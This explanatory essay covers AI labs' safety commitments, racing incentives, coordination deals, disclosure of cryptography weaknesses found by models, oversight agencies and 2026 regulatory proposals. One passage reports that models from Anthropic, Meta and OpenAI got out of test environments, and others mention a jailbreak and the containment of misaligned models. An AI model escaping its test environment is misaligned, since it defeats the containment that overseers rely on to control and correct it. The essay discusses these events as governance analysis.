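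A cautious company might instead have promised to wait unless it had evidence that its rivals were careless. Karnofsky rejected this because companies know little about one another's safeguards or unreleased models, so the rule might force Anthropic into a costly pause that nobody thought useful. He saw the existing clauses mainly as a statement of intentions and did not expect them to do much good or harm. The clauses could matter more if companies let outside evaluators confirm their precautions, since each company would then have the evidence it needed to hold itself to the same standard.

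Other leading developers have also made their promises depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, was less specific. It recommended some measures for the whole industry and said that whether Google adopted them might depend on whether others did.

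OpenAI's clause was the most useful of these to outsiders, because it set conditions they could check and required a public announcement. Its weak point was the judgement about overall risk, because once one dangerous system is available, a company can nearly always argue that a second adds little risk. If several companies reason this way, each one that loosens its safeguards gives the next a better excuse, and the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

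### The argument over broken promises

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its old promises, but he still considered them broken. People had used those promises to decide whether to work for the company, support it or criticise it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against later temptation, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

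Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he considered unworkable, and he did not want the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. But he also thought people should hold it accountable, since otherwise it could benefit from making a promise without facing consequences for breaking it.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, once scolded a critic for doubting that its Responsible Scaling Policy made clear when the company would pause. He later explained that he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of "clear", but a promise to pause would reassure few people if they thought the company could rewrite it first. Well before Anthropic rewrote the policy, another critic raised the problem in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong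 discussion, calling the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and took significant responsibility for the change. But he was surprised by how few critics could say exactly who had promised what, and who had relied on it. Habryka's account is fairly specific, though, and Drake Thomas, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Anthropic who prefers the new policy, supported part of it. Thomas said that he and others had made the commitments sound much firmer in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He thought the policy had played some part in recruitment, though less than an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push forward the limits of AI.

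Karnofsky's own record is better. Habryka said that Karnofsky had always described the policy to him as a looser commitment. Another critic objected that Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments described a promise to delay without mentioning rivals. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected these promises to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses. The paper's short definition contains no exception for rivals' actions, but a later passage proposes one. A reader who saw only the definition, which is the part people usually repeat, would have expected a company to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

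Mowshowitz also objected to Karnofsky's use of the angry reaction as evidence that firm commitments cause trouble. He argued that the anger was how people enforced the commitments. If a company faces no penalty for breaking a promise, the promise will not affect what it does when keeping it would hurt the company.

An example with invented numbers shows how both men could be right. Suppose a model has probably crossed a threshold, and keeping a promise to wait would cost the company $5 billion. Breaking the promise openly would cost it $1 billion in lost staff, customers and trust. Deciding that the evidence is too ambiguous to show that the model has crossed the threshold would cost only $100 million. A company that cared only about money would decide that the evidence was too ambiguous. Angrier critics might raise the penalty for an open breach to $6 billion, but that would only make this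 decision more attractive, which was Karnofsky's worry. His solution lowers the cost of an honest assessment, but only by giving up the delay.

The company could instead let an independent body decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. It could then no longer avoid its promise by skewing the assessment, so the size of the penalty would matter. The company would still break the promise if the penalty were $1 billion, but would keep it if the penalty were $6 billion. A promise to stop therefore needs both an independent assessor and a large penalty, and the old policy did not reliably provide either.

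Williams and Freund suggested less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. Karnofsky thought little would be lost, since he did not believe that such a policy would make any leading company stop for long, and he expected companies that cared less about safety to abandon the promise when it became a burden. He hoped that people would compare the companies' actual Risk Reports and Roadmaps, and that this would push every company to improve.

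Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without thresholds, danger might rise gradually with no single moment that made people stop and think. Karnofsky's gradual scenario from 2022 had the same problem. With a threshold, a company at least knows when to debate the danger.

### The first threshold crossed under the new policy

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account of the acceleration in its research changed across three versions of the document it filed to sell its shares. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what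 its current models had done. The day before, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than the factor of two the threshold requires. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

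Karnofsky believed that crossing roughly the same threshold under the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop or slow down. The new policy calls for security research, close monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, systematic alignment tests and better methods for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's announcement of the crossing gives some support to his view that a company will report one more readily if it does not have to stop. But the announcement appeared in a document for investors, and companies can be sued for misleading investors, so securities law may have encouraged Anthropic's candour more than the new policy did. Zinner found no separate public announcement, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

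Twenty days later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and 14-day wait. None of the policy's competitor clauses clearly required either step. Amodei presented them as a demonstration of the principles he wants in legislation, and he hopes to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic formalises them, it can end the 14-day wait without breaking a promise.

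## Changing what rivals do

Even a developer that keeps all its promises can face danger from models that others build, so Karnofsky's answer to the deployment problem includes trying to change how others behave. Inaction risk falls only if rivals build safer models, build them more slowly, or become easier to contain.

### Deals between companies

In 2022, Karnofsky described two companies that would both prefer to be careful but hurry because each fears the other will get there first. He suggested that they make a deal, anything from exchanging safety research to merging. Each company could then spend more on alignment without worrying that the other would race ahead. They might even let their AI systems inspect each other's projects for danger, as long as the systems passed on only what mattered for safety.

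Companies could also buy stakes in each other, so that the loser of the race would share in the winner's profits. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much this would help. When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, care only about their own success, and µ is 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. If the winner gave the loser 20% of its winnings, the loser would get a quarter as much as the winner kept, so enmity would fall from 1 to 0.75 and the risk to 33%. If the winner gave up a third, the risk would fall to zero. A 5% share would lower the risk only to about 47%.

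Shared ownership also reduces only the financial motive to win. A founder who wants to be the person who builds superintelligence, or who thinks a rival would misuse it, would still want to win.

Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle. Companies that own parts of each other have less reason to compete on speed, but also less reason to compete on price and quality, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent this. A judge would find it hard to tell a deal that protects the world from one that protects profits, because the same deal could do both. Altman's public support for Amodei's call to slow down helped trigger a lawsuit, so even talking about restraint carries legal risk. A deal also lets companies that refuse to join gain ground if its members slow down.

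In the closest recent example, the White House Accord of September 2026, six American companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had gotten out of test environments, so even an honest exchange about what went wrong could be valuable. The president's involvement probably makes such meetings easier to defend in public, but a voluntary accord can't exempt anyone from antitrust law. Its reported terms don't cover equity stakes, mergers or the timing of releases.

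### What to publish and what to keep secret

Karnofsky wanted developers to share some information with everyone, some with a few trusted parties, and some with nobody. A safety technique that works should go to everyone, since even a careless developer may use it if it takes little money or effort. Developers should not share the weights of a dangerous model with anyone. It is harder to decide who should see demonstrations of what a model can do, because they might convince a government that the danger is real, but they might also show a careless developer what is possible and make it hurry.

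This approach is hard to apply because the same fact can be both useful and dangerous. Evidence that a model is dangerous, for example, also shows that it is powerful. Karnofsky hoped that companies would sometimes share such information with other cautious companies without publishing it, but he didn't explain how to decide which companies were cautious enough. He advised companies to start practising these decisions early, and expected their first attempts to be clumsy.

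In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to make an unusually important decision of this kind. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before the models did. The companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and wrote that the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, do not share them.

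OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government about the encryption flaws first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and will not publish their methods, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that the companies have restricted access to the findings and are keeping the exact dates of discovery secret.

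Withholding the details makes more sense here than it would for an ordinary software flaw. A browser maker needs to know exactly where a flaw is before it can fix it. Here the remedy is to replace the old cryptography with an existing standard, which an organisation can do without knowing what is wrong with the old one. Publishing the methods might also have helped other developers get similar results from their own models.

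Even a vague warning helps attackers, because they learn that there is a weakness to find. Suppose an attacker would need 18 months to find it without the warning, but only 12 with it. An organisation that had planned to switch in three years would have been vulnerable for 18 months. If it responds to the warning by switching within seven months, it will never be vulnerable, but if it ignores the warning, it will be vulnerable for 24 months. The announcement therefore helps only if enough organisations act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, but a small hospital may not be able to switch that quickly.

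The official messages also made it hard to judge how urgent the switch was. On December 2, according to The Rupture Brief, three federal bodies stated that there was no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a separate notice that day describing a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Bitcoin owners also struggled to judge their risk, because bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics and the companies did not reveal whether the weaknesses affect it.

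Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. They haven't made clear whether they found the same ones, but if they did, a third company could probably find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Meanwhile, a few people hold knowledge that could be very valuable to a spy. They include officials at the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and might have preferred to keep the weaknesses for itself. It advised an immediate switch instead, which is some evidence that it put defence first.

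On the whole, the companies seem to have chosen sensibly. They gave defenders a warning and a remedy while withholding what would help attackers most. But outsiders can't check whether the companies overstate or understate the danger, and rivals have learned that AI models can now do this kind of work.

### Watching other developers

Careless developers may not respond to warnings, so Karnofsky also wanted someone to watch them. His scenario includes an International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tracks projects that might build transformative AI and tries to restrain or shut down dangerous ones. He left its form open, so it might be a non-profit that inspects companies with their permission or an agency backed by a treaty.

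Karnofsky mostly imagined that IAIA's power would come from its reputation. It would employ leading experts, and governments would usually follow its advice. A legislature could strengthen it by authorising the government in advance to act on its formal recommendations. Companies that rent out computing power might give priority to developers that IAIA approved of. More speculatively, manufacturers could design important chips so that outsiders could monitor their use or even shut them down.

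He thought such monitoring could grow out of voluntary promises. Researchers would agree on tests for dangerous systems, and leading companies would promise not to build or deploy systems that failed. Investors and job applicants would come to expect the same promise from new companies. Governments would eventually write the promise into laws and treaties, and look for secret projects abroad much as the United States looks for signs of nuclear weapons programmes.

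Social pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation, but the agency is most needed for those that don't. It would also have to find hidden projects. Training a leading model is harder to hide because it takes an enormous amount of computing power, but running a stolen copy takes far less.

No existing body has powers close to IAIA's. METR has examined internal models at four leading companies, but only with their permission, and it can't stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) analyses a proposed framework that would give more of this work to CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI would have to evaluate leading models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect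 unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. The framework relies on private assessors, but the Institute suggests that government ones might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

There is even less monitoring between countries. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but each government would learn only what the other chose to report, whereas IAIA would gather information itself.

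### Defensive deployment

A developer can also use its own models to limit the damage that dangerous ones do. If people everywhere use safe models to find and patch security holes, a misaligned model will have fewer holes to exploit. Competition from equally capable safe models will also make it harder for a misaligned model to earn money or win allies. Karnofsky hoped for a cycle in which safe models, because people trusted them, spread widely, attracted more resources, and helped their developers build the next safe generation.

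Karnofsky was fairly hopeful about this in his 2025 interview with Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thought that even a few months with AI at about human level could yield millions of person-years of useful work, including research on making later systems safe. He also argued that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. That is less reassuring for threats where attack is much easier than defence, as he recognised in 2022.

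Fixing flaws in software may achieve little until nearly all of them are fixed. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the exploitable flaws in an important program, and an attacker's model then finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that defenders have already fixed all ten is only about 35%, so the attacker has about a 65% chance of finding a way in. If defenders had fixed 99%, the attacker's chance would fall to about 10%. In practice, similar models probably find similar flaws, which helps defenders who go first, but they are most likely to miss the flaws that a very different model would find.

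OpenAI's Daybreak programme is the clearest recent attempt at defensive deployment, since it gives approved defenders strong hacking models before attackers have them. It has helped defenders find flaws, including 81 in Firefox that were found with the help of GPT-6 Cyber, but it is much less clear that computer systems are safer overall. The number of flaws found doesn't show how many remain, or how many attackers would ever have used. Fixes can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack people who are slow to update.

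Better evidence would come from comparing successful attacks on organisations with early access to those on similar organisations without it. OpenAI could also check how many of the flaws that criminals later exploited were ones its defenders had already fixed. Any estimate of the benefits should subtract the harm OpenAI's agents did when they broke into other organisations' systems.

The cryptography findings perhaps support the idea better. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses before they released the models involved, so defenders got a warning without attackers getting the models. But the companies found them through internal testing, so the findings are a weak argument for releasing such models quickly.

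Defensive deployment is also harder to apply to some dangers than to others. A software company can send a fix to a billion computers overnight. Models might speed up the development of a vaccine against a new virus, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to give it to people. A developer that cites defence to justify releasing a model early should therefore name the threat it expects to reduce.

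The developer also has to be sure that the model is safe, because otherwise it is just racing. Amodei distinguishes Anthropic's strategy of leading by example from a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He still expects AI to be one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

### Drastic measures

Karnofsky accepted that all of this might fail. If dangerous systems were about to appear and even the best safe ones could not contain them, he thought IAIA might recommend that governments suppress AI development, as they have suppressed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments could begin with laws and sanctions, but he was willing to consider cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. A company like Magma could support the recommendation, though he expected the company to have less influence than an effective agency.

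These measures might cause the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent. A government that believed a rival was about to attack its data centres might hurry to use its most powerful system first, and two nuclear powers might go to war. Karnofsky was particularly worried that a badly handled warning would persuade a government to deploy advanced AI before its rivals did. He wanted the people giving the warning to have good relationships with governments long before they needed them. They would also need strong evidence, which a developer in the grey zone lacks.

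Governments have used much milder measures so far. American export controls limit foreign developers' access to advanced chips, which slows them whether or not their projects are dangerous. The US government also used export controls against an American model in 2026, after a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. That episode suggests a state can act quickly against a company within its borders, but stopping a foreign government's project would be far harder.

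Karnofsky's other drastic option is for the careful developer to deploy a model that it knows might cause a catastrophe, because someone else is about to deploy a more dangerous one. He called this a true last resort. Suppose a rival is certain to deploy a model with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer's own model would cut that chance in half. Deploying it reduces the total risk only if the developer's model has less than about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If it would remove only a tenth of the rival's risk, its own risk would have to be below about 2.4%. The developer would need to know the rival's risk, its own model's risk and the reduction quite accurately, when it had little time and a strong motive to trust its own model. It should use that time to alert governments first, because a government might be able to stop the rival without adding a second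 dangerous model.

### Is the race a coordination problem?

The two companies in Karnofsky's 2022 example both wanted to slow down. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, he thought the example explained almost nothing about the real race, because too many people in AI do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He suspected that some would gladly accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history.

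Karnofsky was partly answering a moral objection to his job, which compares it to littering. People who litter can't excuse themselves by pointing out that others do it too, because everyone would be better off if all the people who reasoned that way stopped. Karnofsky agreed about litter but not about AI, since he saw little connection between his own decision to leave the race and anyone else's. If everyone who shared his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thought the overall result would be bad.

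The dispute depends on what companies would choose if they could trust one another. A company might most want to race while its rival holds back, but still prefer that both hold back than that both race. An agreement with penalties for cheating would help it. A company that most wants both to hold back needs only reliable inspections to confirm that its rival is doing so. But a company that would rather everyone race than everyone hold back would gain nothing from an agreement to hold back. Karnofsky thinks too many companies are like that.

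*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, is evidence against him. It had 1,134 signatures by July 28, when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and gained more afterwards. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no single developer is willing to stop, so they must coordinate. In September, Altman and Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's plan for a slower pace, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

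Karnofsky's thought experiment also looks less convincing if these people share his concerns. If they had all left the field, several companies would have lost their scientific leaders, and progress might have slowed considerably.

But signing a statement is easy, and most of the employees who signed do not decide when their companies train or release models. A person can also want the option to slow down later without wanting to slow down now. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the day OpenAI signed the White House Accord, it announced a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. Even if most companies would join an agreement, one that refused could undermine it.

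The two sides agree more about the need for law than this argument suggests. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get the risk really low unless everyone had to follow the same rules. Amodei warns that one company could endanger the public by defecting, even if all the others behaved safely. A law can bind companies that want to race as well as those that would rather not, and it avoids the antitrust problem because competitors do not have to agree on anything.

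The dispute matters more for what a company should do before such a law exists. If rivals would slow down once they could trust one another, a company should work on inspections and make offers that others can accept. If rivals want to race regardless, the company may do better to develop safety measures that burden developers so little that even these rivals will use them. Karnofsky favours the second approach, and thinks companies can get large safety benefits without losing much competitiveness.

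Amodei's attempt to lead by example is similar. Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to lead on both safety and capability encourages its rivals to race on both. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to make this a worthwhile trade-off. He also notes that a company can set a good example from second place.

A company could test which view of its rivals is right by publicly offering to slow down if named competitors did the same and let inspectors check. Involving the government would reduce the antitrust risk. If all the competitors refused, the company would have lost little, and Karnofsky's view would look stronger. If some accepted, it would have gained much more than it could by waiting.

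### What the recent proposals require

None of the three main proposals of 2026 legally requires anyone to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It doesn't ask for a slowdown, and the employees promise nothing on behalf of their companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

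Amodei's November proposals go much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for legislation:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a leading model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine these models, and the government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
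- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate how quickly AI advances across the whole industry.

The power to block a model is probably the most important of these. It would give the government an authority CAISI would lack under the framework described above, and it would cover models a company never planned to sell. Amodei wants a well-defined process for such decisions, so officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. The last principle would be the hardest to write into law, since a regulator would have to measure how capable AI is and decide how fast it should improve.

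Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they followed the federal rules. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points. Liability alone would not be enough, because a company can't compensate anyone after a large enough catastrophe.

For now, these principles are not binding, though Anthropic has begun to follow some of them. Their prospects depend on Congress, where Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be ready to cooperate because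 they have seen what happened without regulation.

The White House Accord contains promises by companies, but they concern safety controls rather than speed. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. Trump called the Accord morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal requirements. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, which may matter a good deal if it wants government contracts or favourable export rules. But this pressure depends on Trump staying interested.

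Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only a start. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If companies keep their promises, the Accord may make their models safer without slowing any of the companies down. The Accord covers no Chinese developer, and its measures could still become law.

### China and the leaders' motives

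Many opponents of regulation argue that if America slows down, China will take the lead. In response, Amodei proposes combining rules at home with measures that hold China back. According to Stanton, he wants stronger controls on exports of chips and the equipment for making them, and an end to Chinese developers' remote use of foreign data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and research secrets, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers.

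Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the objection exaggerates the cost of safety rules. It puts America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one and estimates that the proposed safety laws would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. Even a 2% increase would reduce the advantage only to about 9.8 to one.

That is a good answer for rules that require tests and reports, but Amodei's speed limit would delay companies as well as cost them money. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait between generations delayed superintelligence by 126 days. If only American companies had to wait, a Chinese developer a year behind would still be behind, but one three months behind could overtake them. The argument for pacing therefore depends on the size of the American lead and whether export controls can preserve it.

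An agreement that included China would avoid this problem. As Astral Codex Ten points out, most people who want a pause are asking for a mutual one. Amodei's September plan also called for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The controls make coordination harder, because China has reason to distrust an offer from a country that is trying to hold it back. But the United States could also offer to loosen them in exchange for China's cooperation. Each government would need to check that the other was complying with any agreement, a job Karnofsky imagined for IAIA.

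Others doubt the motives of the companies asking for rules. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell its shares. A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind it. Anthropic could also afford expensive tests and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor could.

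This suspicion applies to some of Amodei's proposals more than others. A waiting period for significantly more capable models would restrict whoever has the best model most, and that may well be Anthropic. A limit on the rate of industry-wide progress could protect the leader if it stopped rivals from catching up. Legislators could reduce this danger by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models and letting less advanced developers improve freely until they caught up.

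Karpf also asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei himself argues that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But a regulator would need people who understand the models well enough to disagree with the companies that build them. Cohen told Stanton that some of this expertise must exist outside AI companies. Without it, an agency with the power to block a model would have to ask the model's developer whether to block it.
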